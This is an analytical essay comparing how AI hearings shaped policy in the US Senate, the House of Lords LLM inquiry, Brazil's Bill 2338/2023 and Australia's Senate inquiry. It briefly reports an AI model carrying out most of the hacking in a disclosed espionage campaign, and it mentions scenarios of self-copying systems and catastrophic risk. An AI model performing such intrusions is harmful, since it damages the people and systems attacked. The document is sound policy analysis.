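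A bigger problem is how Leach selected and read the passages. Leach starts from the view that AI models copy rather than learn, and concludes that the technology will never live up to its promoters' claims. Leach then looked for assumptions that rest on "industry-dominated framings of the public interest". Leach is open about this, and critical research often works this way. But anyone looking for such passages in 15 hours of testimony will find some, and Leach did not use a second coder, count how often each idea appeared or search for counterexamples.

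Some of the quotations show this effect. Leach cites Senator Amy Klobuchar's phrase about an "American way of putting things in place" as an example of AI nationalism, just before a company executive's plea for a light touch. In the full sentence, Klobuchar called for guardrails so that the United States would not have to defer to other countries' rules. Leach also quotes Altman's concern for small companies and open-source developers as support for "unfettered AI development". Altman was explaining which systems should be exempt from licensing, and then said that others should need a licence "in a very intense way". The study does not discuss licensing, which was the main proposal at the first two hearings and is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody was willing to restrain the industry.

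The order of events also sometimes conflicts with Leach's argument. To show that senators adopted the idea of inevitability, Leach quotes Dally's remark that the AI genie was already out of the bottle and then Booker's use of the same metaphor. But Booker used it in May, before Dally did in September.

Leach is still right that the subcommittee dismissed a pause without a serious argument and rarely questioned claims about benefits. Russell told the July hearing that AI matching human abilities would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, and no senator asked how he had arrived at that figure. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* explains a similar figure as the present value of raising everyone's living standards to a rich country's level, which would increase world output about tenfold. Still, it would be odd to treat Russell as a promoter of AI, since his written statement (Russell, 2023, *Stuart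 Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*) described a decade of research on how humans could keep power over systems more powerful than themselves.

### From the testimony to the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In early September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a short outline for a law, the Bipartisan Framework for US AI Act. It was the main subject of the hearing on 12 September, according to the legal news site Conventus Law. The framework would require companies to register with an independent oversight body and get a licence if they developed advanced general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. These requirements combined Altman's approach with something close to Montgomery's. Licence holders would have to test models before release and report harmful incidents. The framework also proposed letting people sue AI companies, tightening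 export controls and requiring developers to disclose information about their training data.

At first glance, testimony seems to have persuaded senators to support licensing. In his opening statement in May, Blumenthal proposed testing, disclosure, liability and limits on some uses, but not licensing. Altman then proposed it, and Graham and Welch took up the idea enthusiastically. By July, Blumenthal listed a licensing regime first among the "core standards" on which he saw bipartisan agreement. Two months later, it was the first item in the framework.

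It is hard to tell whether the hearing itself shaped the framework. Altman told Graham that OpenAI had already been calling for licences, and Blumenthal had met Altman in private, so Altman may well have influenced the framework outside the hearing. Welch had also introduced a bill for a federal digital commission the year before. The hearing plausibly added a public request for regulation from a company that would be subject to it, which Durbin called "historic" and which made the idea easier for both parties to support.

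Blumenthal credited testimony with another proposal, a bill to exclude AI from Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from liability for what their users post. In July, he said that witnesses had told the subcommittee Section 230 should not cover AI, and that he and Hawley had introduced the bill "based on that feedback". Senators rarely attribute a bill to witnesses so plainly. But in May he had said that he advocated abolishing Section 230 about 15 years earlier. Durbin was the first to ask a witness about it, and he quoted a podcast in which Altman had already agreed that it did not apply. So the senators already had the idea, and the witnesses mostly showed them that the companies would not fight for the protection, at least in public.

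Blumenthal, the chair, introduced the idea of incident reporting himself. In July, he described how aviation authorities collect accident reports and asked whether the witnesses would favour a similar duty for AI companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript notes that they nodded. Someone comparing the framework with a summary of the hearing could easily mistake the idea for an expert recommendation.

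Russell had recommended a way to shut down dangerous systems, and Blumenthal remarked that Microsoft called this "safety brakes". The framework required safety brakes, but it used the term for telling people when AI makes a decision about them and giving them a right to human review. Those are reasonable protections for someone denied a loan, but they would not stop a program that was copying itself across the internet. A search for matching words would wrongly count Russell's proposal as adopted.

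Congress did not enact the licensing regime, the oversight body or the Section 230 bill. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the narrower Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before release. By then Altman was speaking against government approval of new models. New bills revived the idea in 2026, but it had not become federal law by late that year. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including ones made with AI. Blumenthal had mentioned such images in July 2023 and Klobuchar co-sponsored the act, but it went through a different committee.

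### The closed AI Insight Forums

The day after the September hearing, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a rival series of meetings (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*, Tech Policy Press). He held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023, with more than 150 guests in total. The first brought Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology executives together with union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few researchers. The press and public could not attend, and senators could not question the guests as they would at a hearing.

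The guest list for the first forum drew most of the criticism. Hawley stayed away and compared the event to a cocktail party for big technology companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that executives could speak to senators without facing hard questions in public. Schumer's guests included more labour and civil rights representatives than Blumenthal's panels did, and later forums were broader still. The complaint about the guest list therefore applies at least as well to the hearings, but the complaint about secrecy does not apply to them because they were public.

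Members who grandstand for the cameras might listen better in closed sessions, and a company's chief executive might admit more, but nobody outside the room can check whether either happened. In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a policy roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defence. It left most regulation to the committees and did not propose a licensing agency. Many guests had submitted written statements, but without transcripts, outsiders cannot tell whether someone in the room argued the senators out of licensing or whether the senators had never wanted it.

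### How the forecasts turned out

Amodei's biological forecast was the most precise. He gave a range of two to three years, which meant July 2025 to July 2026, and told Hawley to concentrate on 2025 and 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took comparable precautions with a new agent two months later. The companies' own assessments roughly matched his timing, but saying that a danger can't be ruled out is a weaker claim than his scenario, in which AI supplies every missing step. No large-scale biological attack carried out with AI's help was publicly known by late 2026. That doesn't refute him, since he was forecasting what AI would be able to do and asking for safeguards against it.

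Marcus underestimated how fast AI would progress. He guessed "maybe let's say it's 50 years" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and said that in 20 years people would laugh at how poorly the systems of 2023 planned and reasoned. Those systems looked that poor after about three years. By late 2026, AI agents were finishing software projects that take skilled people a day or more, and AI had proved famous conjectures in mathematics. People still disagree about what counts as general intelligence, so his 50-year guess has not strictly been proved wrong, but it looks far too long.

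Bengio's forecast that superhuman AI would arrive in a few years to a couple of decades was hard to get wrong, and it could still prove right. Blumenthal left out the upper end of that range when he restated it as "perhaps just a couple of years". His version failed in the summer of 2025, when that time had passed and no company had a system that was superhuman in all areas.

Booker correctly predicted that nobody would pause. One reason he gave was that no institution had the power to enforce a pause. Congress could have created such an institution, so as a senator he had some influence over whether a pause would happen.

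## The House of Lords inquiry into large language models, 2023–2024

Two months after his Senate testimony, Stuart Russell gave evidence to a committee of the House of Lords, the UK Parliament's unelected upper house. In July 2023, the Communications and Digital Committee had begun an inquiry into what the UK should do over the following one to three years about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. According to its final report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the committee's 13 members questioned 41 witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence.

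Seventeen of the witnesses (41%) worked for companies, counting an investor and a lawyer at a commercial firm. That is close to the technology industry's share of Blumenthal's panels. Nine were officials, regulators or ministers, whereas the Senate subcommittee had heard no federal officials. Eight came from universities, five from research institutes and similar bodies, and two from trade associations. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft sent witnesses. OpenAI submitted only written evidence, and Anthropic is not on the list of witnesses. The National Union of Journalists and several writers' groups also submitted written evidence, but nobody from a union testified in person.

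### Putting the weighing in writing

The Lords committee named the person behind most claims, cited the question number or submission in a footnote, and set out its own views in 61 numbered conclusions and recommendations. This record shows outsiders more about how the committee weighed its witnesses than a Senate hearing does, where they have to guess from a senator's next question.

Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company that publishes open models, asked the Government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". Six paragraphs after quoting him, the committee recommended making "market competition an explicit policy objective", and added that this did not mean backing open models over closed ones. The shared phrase "an explicit policy objective" is distinctive enough to suggest that it came from Brooks, but the committee left out "open innovation", the part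 of his request that would have helped his company most.

The committee also expressed its forecasts in a few phrases, such as "realistic possibility", "highly likely" and "almost certain". British intelligence analysts use the same phrases on a published scale, where they mean roughly 40 to 50%, 80 to 90%, and at least 95%. The committee gave no percentages and did not say whether it was following that scale. It was more exact about the size of a harm, because it borrowed the categories in the Government's National Risk Register.

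| Risk | Size of harm | Likelihood and time span | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term security | Minor to moderate: at most 200 deaths, or hundreds of millions of pounds | The most immediate risks over the next three years, some of them already present | Security firms, Europol, the Internet Watch Foundation, the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Catastrophic | More than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or £10 billion in damage | "Not likely" within three years, but "cannot be ruled out" | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Royal Academy of Engineering, the science department, part of one hearing |
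| Existential | A global threat to human life | "Almost certain" not to happen within three years, "highly likely" not to within ten | Two professors, Microsoft, the Oxford Internet Institute, surveys |

The near-term risks were cyberattacks, terrorism, synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and disinformation. The committee described a "reasonable worst case" for each and handled some of this evidence carefully. Lyric Jain, whose company Logically sells services against disinformation, told members that Russia's campaign in the 2016 US election had cost $10 million to $20 million and that experts thought $1,000 would now be enough. He later put content creation and testing at 60 to 80% of the original cost, which leaves at least $2 million that a language model would not obviously save. The committee made the weaker and more believable claim that someone could generate comparable *materials*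 for $1,000.

The evidence for the catastrophic category is much thinner. The committee had in mind an attack with a biological or chemical agent, far more destructive hacking tools, or the failure of a model that ran something like the electricity grid. It based its judgement that such a catastrophe was "less likely within the next three years" on five written submissions, three of them from AI developers, and on two questions from one hearing. The answers to those questions, recorded in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), were mostly about superintelligence and human extinction. Nobody estimated the chance of an event that kills a thousand people. Angela McLean, the Government's chief scientific adviser, confirmed that there were no agreed warning signs for catastrophic risk, which the committee called an "intelligence blind spot".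 The committee may well have been right that a catastrophe was not likely, but it is hard to see how it could have known.

### Blunsom and Russell on extinction

Baroness Stowell, the Conservative peer who chaired the committee, opened a session on 19 September 2023 by asking whether LLMs posed a limited risk or an existential one, and hoped for a simple answer. Phil Blunsom, a professor at Oxford and chief scientist of the LLM company Cohere, said the risk was limited. He saw no "strong existential risk" that would need a national response like those to nuclear proliferation or climate change.

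Russell said he "would not completely disagree" about the models of the day. He thought they were one part of what superintelligence would require, and that the biggest missing part was the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, which many groups were working on. Some of his colleagues thought the world might have "as little as five years" to work out what to do. He was more conservative, but could not say with any certainty that it would take more than 20 years.

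Stowell asked what such a disaster would look like. Russell described a system that pursues a badly chosen objective to its logical conclusion. He also described a slower route, in which AI systems that talk to hundreds of millions of people make countries more hostile to each other until those countries fight a nuclear war without knowing why. Lord Griffiths said it "frightened the life out of" him.

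When Stowell asked for a further point, Russell explained why planning is hard for machines. A program that plays the board game Go can look 60 or 70 moves ahead. For a robot that sends its motors a command every millisecond, looking that many steps ahead would cover less than a tenth of a second. People manage by first deciding, for example, to attend a committee meeting and only later deciding which foot to move. Baroness Harding then brought the session back to risks within one to three years. No member asked Blunsom to respond to Russell, or asked either of them for a probability.

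The committee concluded that existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten. The three-year judgement is well supported, since even the more worried witness thought existing models lacked an essential ability. The ten-year judgement is not well supported, because Blunsom and the Oxford Internet Institute were describing current models, and Microsoft's witness only expected AI safety to mature. Some surveys gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, but that is a different event from extinction, and other respondents thought it unlikely.

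The committee quoted Russell's remark about 20 years but left out the five-year estimate he attributed to his colleagues. Blumenthal had made the opposite omission, leaving out the upper end of Bengio's range. Because the committee was judging what would happen within a decade, it needed to explain why it discounted the experts who expected trouble sooner.

On the intelligence analysts' scale, an event that is "highly likely" not to happen within ten years still has a 10 to 20% chance of happening in that time. The committee surely didn't mean that, because it also called the risk a "remote chance", which is at most about 5% on the same scale. In the executive summary, the committee went further and called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated". That word does not appear in the chapter on risk, where the committee described the question as "highly disputed".

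Russell also worried about how long preparation would take. If it takes 15 years to learn how to build AI that people can control, there is reason to start now even if a disaster is unlikely in the next ten years. The committee's judgements about how likely a disaster is within a given period don't address this.

### Whether distant risks crowded out present ones

Several witnesses thought the Government was paying too much attention to extreme risks. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told the committee that the Government had "pivoted" into "the tunnel of safety and security risks" and was neglecting skills, adoption by industry and workers whose jobs AI would disrupt. The Open Data Institute thought big technology companies had largely shaped the narrow agenda of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned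 that large AI companies could use "speculative claims of AI risk" to win protection from competitors. Hall wanted more public support for the rest of AI policy, while Andreessen Horowitz had investments to protect, so their agreement is slightly stronger evidence than agreement between two investors would be.

The committee added its own timeline, in which the Government disbanded two advisory bodies with broad remits during 2023, renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute.

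Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce, replied that there was "a certain urgency to the national security challenge" and that the Government had to deal with this before really thinking about opportunities. McLean said the work was still balanced, even if the rhetoric had changed. Russell rejected the idea of a trade-off. When Baroness Featherstone asked whether safety rules would harm innovation, he answered that there would be "benefits only if safety". Besides the recalls he had proposed to the Senate, he wanted developers to prove before release that they met a regulator's safety requirements, as the builders of nuclear plants must. A system that copied itself, broke into other computers or advised terrorists on biological weapons would fail those requirements.

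The committee sided with Hall and asked the Government to "rebalance". Its case was good on ministers' attention but weaker on spending. In the Government's response, Donelan (2024), the science secretary, listed £1.5 billion for computing infrastructure and £100 million for the AI Safety Institute. Stowell (2024) answered that ministers had conceived many of the commercial and research programmes before the shift that worried the committee, which is consistent with Donelan's figures.

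One of the committee's citations on this subject is misleading. In its report, the committee questions the growing focus on making "AI systems safe" instead of the "arguably harder" task of encouraging responsible innovation and adoption, citing Russell in a footnote. In the transcript, Russell objected that developers build a system first and try to make it safe afterwards, when they should design safe systems from the start. The committee therefore used his call for stricter safety rules to support a turn towards innovation. It quoted the same answer correctly in a later chapter and went on to recommend that the institute encourage systems that are "safe by design".

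### What the Government did with the recommendations

The committee thought it was too early for a law solely about LLMs, but it wanted mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, with powers to suspend a release or recall a model. Russell had asked for recalls in September. But on the gap in recall powers, the committee's footnotes cite written evidence from the campaign group Reset and the AI minister's answers, so Russell's testimony is not the best explanation for the recommendation.

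Donelan agreed that an LLM law would be premature and that some binding rules would "ultimately be required". The Conservatives lost power in July 2024, so a Labour minister replied when the Lords finally debated the report that November (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). Labour had promised legislation on the most powerful models, but by late 2026 it had not introduced a bill, and two more parliamentary committees were calling for one. Companies still submitted their models for testing voluntarily.

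The Government did rebalance towards opportunity in January 2025, when it published an action plan that put economic growth first. This matched the committee's advice, but the new government had its own reasons to pursue growth. The next month it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. This was the opposite of what the committee had wanted, which was for the institute to hire ethicists and find ways to reduce discrimination.

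The committee made little progress on regulatory capture, where officials come to serve the companies they are supposed to regulate. It had recommended that departments measure how new rules affect competition, have people attack draft policies to test them, and consult the public on technical standards. Donelan responded by pointing to the institute's declarations of interest. Stowell wrote back that the safeguards had to go "beyond declaring interests". In a second letter, Donelan replied that the Government now had its own experts, including people with experience at leading AI companies. This makes officials less dependent on outside advice, but it is a strange answer to a committee worried about industry influence and groupthink. She did not promise any of the three measures.

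The committee came closer to choosing between opposing witnesses on copyright than on any other subject. Dan Conway of the Publishers Association said that LLMs were infringing copyright "on an absolutely massive scale". Microsoft wrote that mining publicly available and legally accessed works was "not copyright infringement", and OpenAI wrote that nobody could train a leading model without copyrighted material. Hayleigh Bosher, a copyright scholar at Brunel University, advised members to focus on the purpose of copyright rather than the technical process. The committee largely took this approach. It accepted that the law was complex and left the legal dispute between Conway and Microsoft open, but found it unfair for companies to profit from other people's work without permission or payment.

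The committee therefore asked the Government to state its view of the law, and to prepare legislation if the two industries had not agreed a voluntary code by spring 2024. The talks failed. Stowell called the Government's record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating", and Donelan conceded only that the law "may require" clarification. In December 2024 the Labour government proposed to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out, but backed away after artists protested. Peers repeatedly tried to add a duty of disclosure for developers to the bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Commons refused, and the Act only required ministers to report on the subject by March 2026.

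A dispute between two contributors to the inquiry, Getty Images and Stability AI, reached the High Court. Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK, and it lost most of its remaining claims in November 2025. The committee had warned that courts might decide such cases on narrow grounds. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister at the time, had told members that a developer could easily train its model in another country.

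### The forecasts by late 2026

The committee's three-year forecast period ends in February 2027. By December 2026, no LLM was publicly known to have caused a catastrophe on the scale in the table. This only weakly supports the committee's forecast, since "not likely" could mean a 30% chance or a 1% chance, and three years without a catastrophe would be unsurprising either way. The forecast about extinction within three years was even harder to prove wrong, because nobody would be alive to do so if extinction occurred.

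The committee's other forecasts are easier to check. It thought open models were unlikely to overtake the best closed ones within three years, and in late 2026 they were still some months behind. It also saw a "realistic possibility" of unexpected leaps in problem-solving, and these occurred. Its prediction that "some automation of model development may occur" was too cautious, since by autumn 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies.

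The committee expected LLMs to make existing kinds of cyberattack easier and cheaper, and to pose qualitatively new dangers later. It cited a government assessment that AI was unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025. That assessment was correct, but only narrowly. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which its model had done most of the hacking. A year later the strongest models could break into a hardened test network without human help, at least when nobody was defending it.

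The ten-year judgement runs until 2034. It was based partly on the view that LLMs could not make and carry out long-term plans. By late 2026, AI agents could finish day-long software tasks. Those tasks are still far from the planning Russell had in mind, but a committee repeating the inquiry could no longer rely on his 2023 description of what the models lacked.

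## Brazil's Senate hearings and its AI bill, 2022–2026

Unlike the Lords committee, which made recommendations that ministers were free to reject, Brazil's Senate worked on a draft law. A commission of legal experts heard witnesses in 2022 and wrote a bill, which the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced in May 2023 as Bill 2338/2023. A committee of senators then held more hearings and rewrote the text several times before the Senate passed it in December 2024. Readers can therefore compare drafts from before and after much of the testimony, which is rarely possible in the American and British cases.

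### The commission of jurists

Pacheco created the commission on 17 February 2022, according to Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022), a speech by the commission's president. Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* states that the commission was to draft a text that could replace three existing AI bills. One of them, Bill 21/2020, had already passed the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. It consisted mostly of general principles and, as a rule, made companies liable only if they were at fault.

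All 18 members of the commission were lawyers. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on one of Brazil's highest courts, presided, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur, the member responsible for drafting. According to the bill's official explanatory note, the commission heard more than 70 experts from civil society, government, universities and business. The note does not break this number down by group. The commission also received 102 written submissions.

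Industry was represented at these hearings. The Federal Senate's programme for one panel lists five guests, from Brasscom, which represents technology companies; the National Confederation of Industry (CNI); the government's industrial development agency; the children's rights group Instituto Alana; and Panóptico, a project that monitors police use of facial recognition. The panel had an hour and 45 minutes to cover public security, child protection, public services and innovation in industry, so no guest can have had time to explain much.

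On 18 May 2022 the commission met to take stock of the hearings, and Mendes described a consensus among the experts (Senado Federal, 2022). Blumenthal also told his subcommittee what its witnesses agreed on, but Bengio was sitting in front of him and could correct him. At the commission's own meeting, witnesses from the earlier hearings had no chance to correct Mendes.

In its open letter *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of 51 digital rights groups and academic organisations, welcomed the commission but objected from the start to the commission's lack of diversity. The education charity Ação Educativa reports in *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) that the commission had no Black or Indigenous jurists and nobody to represent the people AI products affect, and that its members were chosen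 with little attention to regional balance. The charity adds that the wider range of witnesses at the hearings partly made up for this.

### The senators' committee

The Senate set up its temporary committee on AI on 15 August 2023 to examine the jurists' work and related bills, according to the official report by the rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes. The committee had 120 days to finish but took almost 16 months. At a meeting in April 2024, its chair, Carlos Viana, called the jurists' work a first step and said he wanted to hear every sector, according to Senado Federal (2024).

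In her master's dissertation at the University of Brasília, *A construção da governança algorítmica no Brasil*, Ana Luíza de Oliveira Gomes (2026) analysed the committee's 14 hearings. Ten took place within about two weeks in October and November 2023, and the other four between July and September 2024. She counted 104 speakers, 89 of them outside guests.

| Role in the hearings | Speakers |
|---|---|
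| Civil society | 43 |
| Professors and researchers | 22 |
| Government and other public bodies | 17 |
| Members of Congress | 14 |
| Business owners and executives | 6 |
| International representatives | 2 |

The count of six business speakers is misleadingly low, because Ana Luíza Gomes classes trade associations as civil society. The 43 civil society speakers include representatives of the banks' federation, the São Paulo industrial federation, the telecoms companies and the software companies. At least 11 of the 43 spoke for business associations, so at least 17 speakers in total represented business.

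Her most critical finding is that only five speakers (4.8%) represented groups outside the technical and political elite: an Indigenous leader, a Black activist, a trade unionist and two musicians. That figure depends heavily on whom she counted. The five include Marisa Monte, one of Brazil's most famous singers. They exclude Tarcízio Silva, who wrote a book on algorithmic racism, because he was classified by his post at the Mozilla Foundation. Her count of 28 women and 76 men is harder to dispute.

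At least five of the speakers, including Mendes, had been members of the commission of jurists. Senators had good reason to ask these drafters what their clauses meant, but when the drafters said that the approach was sound, they were judging their own work.

### The dispute and the evidence

The jurists' draft sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by the state, and set stricter duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing. People affected by an AI decision could ask for an explanation, contest the decision and, in many cases, have a human review it. Developers and operators of high-risk systems would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless.

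Many digital rights groups supported this approach. Data Privacy Brasil's public statement, *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), praised a later draft for keeping it. The group's co-founder, Bruno Bioni, had been one of the jurists, so its support was expected. The left-wing newspaper Brasil de Fato reported that CNI, Google and Meta resisted the bill. Business witnesses at the senators' hearings mostly talked about innovation, competitiveness and whether companies could realistically comply.

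The best-known Brazilian evidence of harm concerned facial recognition. In 2019 researchers linked to Panóptico counted 151 arrests made with the technology, and about 90% of the 42 people whose race they could establish were Black. That figure is hard to interpret because about half the arrests were in Bahia, where roughly four in five people are Black or of mixed race, and because it doesn't show how many of the arrests were mistakes. It is a good reason to require testing and publish error rates, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a bank's credit model needs the same rules.

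The evidence on innovation costs was also weak. Nobody had yet complied with a law like this one, so companies could not report what compliance had cost them. The closest substitute was the European Commission's 2021 estimate for its proposed AI law, which also sorts systems by risk. For a high-risk system worth €170,000, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and outside checks another €3,000 to €7,500, together 5 to 9% of the system's value. That expense would matter little to a large bank but might matter to a start-up with one product. The Commission was also defending its proposal, which gave it a reason to choose low figures.

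Ana Luíza Gomes used software to group the words in the transcripts by topic. About 33% of the text concerned governance and risk, 36% concerned innovation and Brazil's place in the world, and the rest was mostly procedure. From this she infers that the committee kept the two sides in balance, alternating between them. When one topic took up more of a hearing, the other took up less, but that is partly because the shares must add up to 100%. Equal time also doesn't mean the two sides had equally good evidence.

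### How two provisions changed

The committee published several drafts. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, a speaker at one of its meetings said each version was meant to provoke changes. The same speaker claimed there had been hundreds of public hearings, although the senators' committee held 14. After the rapporteur presented a draft in 2024, senators asked to submit new amendments and hold further hearings, so the last four panels could comment on actual clauses.

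| Text | Content-recommendation algorithms | Copyrighted works used to train AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jurists' draft, December 2022 | Not on the high-risk list | Free use for research, journalism, museums, archives and libraries, under conditions |
| Rapporteur's draft, November 2024 | High risk if they work at large scale to maximise the time people spend on a platform | Developers must disclose the works they used; owners can refuse, and must be paid for commercial use |
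| Senate text, December 2024 | Off the high-risk list | As in November |

It is unclear who got recommendation algorithms onto the high-risk list. João Brant and Samara Castro, two digital policy officials from the president's office, spoke at the hearings, and either may have argued for the listing. But the government could also have given the rapporteur its views outside the hearings. Because a separate bill to regulate social media had stalled in the Chamber, its supporters also had a reason to try again through the AI bill.

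On 3 December 2024 the committee postponed its vote because government and opposition senators objected to two points in the text, and the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, gave them 48 hours to respond, Congresso em Foco reported. They reached a deal two days later. According to Brasil de Fato, the dispute was over passages that required AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation, and Gomes cut some of them to get the bill through. The new text also dropped the clause on recommendation algorithms and left the regulation of online content to a separate law.

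Party bargaining, probably helped by lobbying, can explain the change, but new testimony can't, because the last hearing had been three months earlier, on 4 September. Brasil de Fato, which sympathised with the bill's supporters, reported that an earlier attempt to vote had failed because of pressure from technology companies and CNI and resistance on the right. The committee approved the deal by a symbolic vote, in which members don't record their individual positions, so there is no record of who gave way, as with the private amendments in a Commons select committee.

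The copyright provisions, by contrast, expanded. The jurists had proposed only an exception that let certain institutions use works without permission. On 8 April 2024, organisations from music, film and television, publishing, drama and journalism wrote to senators asking them to add protection for creators and performers, in a letter published by the record companies' association Pro-Música Brasil (2024). Later drafts had a whole section on copyright. The musicians Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat and the president of the newspapers' association also spoke at the hearings, but their testimony fails the test set out earlier, because the letter from the same industries explains the change at least as well. The musicians still got from Brazil's Senate the right to payment that British creators had sought from Parliament without success.

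Artists gained a section in the bill, while workers lost protections that earlier drafts had included. Data Privacy Brasil regretted that loss even as it endorsed the November text. Two musicians and one trade unionist spoke for their groups, so the number of witnesses doesn't explain the difference. Newspapers and record companies sided with the artists, while employers, including CNI, opposed the workers.

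Ana Luíza Gomes argues that the hearings had more influence than this, inspiring new bills and amendments that the committee then incorporated. But when she compares the texts, she links each change to a senator's bill or amendment and the theme of a hearing, never to a named witness. At one point she describes the final wording only as "possible expansions" of the jurists' text. This is evidence that senators and witnesses discussed the same subjects, which they would have done even if the testimony had not influenced the bill.

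### What the jurists contributed and what they missed

In almost ten months, and with no need to win votes, the jurists produced a bill of 45 articles and a report of more than 900 pages, with a study of AI regulation in over 30 countries. After an ordinary hearing, someone still has to turn the testimony into clauses, and Blumenthal and Hawley produced only a short outline after two hearings. The jurists also set the terms of the later debate. The senators' first hearing, on 17 October 2023, was about the jurists' report, and classification by risk, impact assessments and individual rights all remained in the text the Senate passed. Probably no single witness in the nine cases had as much influence on a bill. California's expert group later wrote advice for lawmakers but left the drafting to them.

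The jurists could also decide which earlier work to ignore. A critic writing on the news site RedeGN complained that they started afresh without explaining why they had set aside the Chamber's Bill 21/2020, which deputies had passed after holding hearings. In Brazil, the house where a bill starts has the final say on the other house's amendments, so a new Senate bill gave senators the last word that deputies would have had if the Senate had amended the Chamber's bill. Pacheco probably knew this, though nothing proves that he intended it.

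The most serious omission was probably technical expertise. A commission of lawyers can write a workable rule on the burden of proof, but it would struggle to judge what a test would cost a small company or whether it would detect bias. The two sides had the weakest evidence on those questions. Engineers and economists could speak as witnesses, but they had no vote on the draft. The jurists delivered their report on 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT, and the draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Large language models had already existed for several years, and a computer scientist on the commission might have insisted on a clause about them, though nobody could blame the jurists for missing ChatGPT itself.

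It is less clear how the lack of Black and Indigenous members affected the commission's draft. Ação Educativa points out that the jurists did not adopt the ban on facial recognition that civil society groups had recommended. Their draft allowed police to use it continuously in public places only under a specific federal law and with a judge's permission. A more representative commission might have gone further. But the senators heard a somewhat wider range of people, and campaigners did not get a full ban from them either. The Senate text prohibited live identification in public places, with exceptions for the police.

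### The vote and the Chamber of Deputies

The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, under an urgent procedure and after almost 200 amendments, as Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. The Chamber then started its own review in a special committee, which held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). The committee's chair, Luísa Canziani, had been the rapporteur for Bill 21/2020, the lighter bill that this one had displaced.

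Despite more testimony, the Chamber had still not voted on the bill in June 2026, when its president, Hugo Motta, said that the bill would advance only after talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report. Motta had good reason to want a deal, since the Senate could undo any changes the deputies made. By mid-July Congress had put the vote off until after the October elections, the business site Startupi reported in *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

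On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). It was still there in early November, when Caldero described the duty to pay rights holders as part of the text in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). If deputies amend the bill, it goes back to a Senate with many new members, because two-thirds of the seats were up for election in October.

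## Australia's Senate inquiry into adopting AI, 2024

Australian senators who disagree with their committee's report can publish a dissent or additional comments with it, so their disagreements are easier to trace than those in Brazil's Senate. In 2024, senators from three parties and one independent heard the same witnesses on AI and published different conclusions.

The Senate created the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024 to study the opportunities and effects of AI's spread in Australia. Its remit covered bias and error, foreign regulation, the local AI industry, threats to democracy and environmental damage. The committee received 245 public submissions and held six public hearings between May and September, according to *Introduction and background*, the opening chapter of its final report (Parliament of Australia). The Senate then extended the deadline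 by two months so the committee could see whether AI affected the US election.

Labor, the governing party, had only two of the six seats, including that of the chair, Tony Sheldon. James McGrath and Linda Reynolds belonged to the conservative opposition, the Coalition. The other members were David Shoebridge of the Greens and David Pocock, an independent. The Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists Reynolds as a Labor senator, a misprint that would lead readers to think the later split crossed party lines.

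Witnesses included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the Human Rights Commissioner, the electoral commissioner, university researchers and campaigners for digital rights and AI safety. The Australian Council of Trade Unions also testified, whereas no union had appeared before Blumenthal's subcommittee or the Lords committee. Three of the 13 recommendations dealt with people at work. The testimony may have had little influence on these, since Sheldon had led the transport workers' union before he entered the Senate.

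### What Amazon, Google and Meta did not answer

Senators asked the companies at the hearings whether they trained AI models on their customers' data, then sent them long lists of written questions. The committee set out the replies in its chapter *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*.

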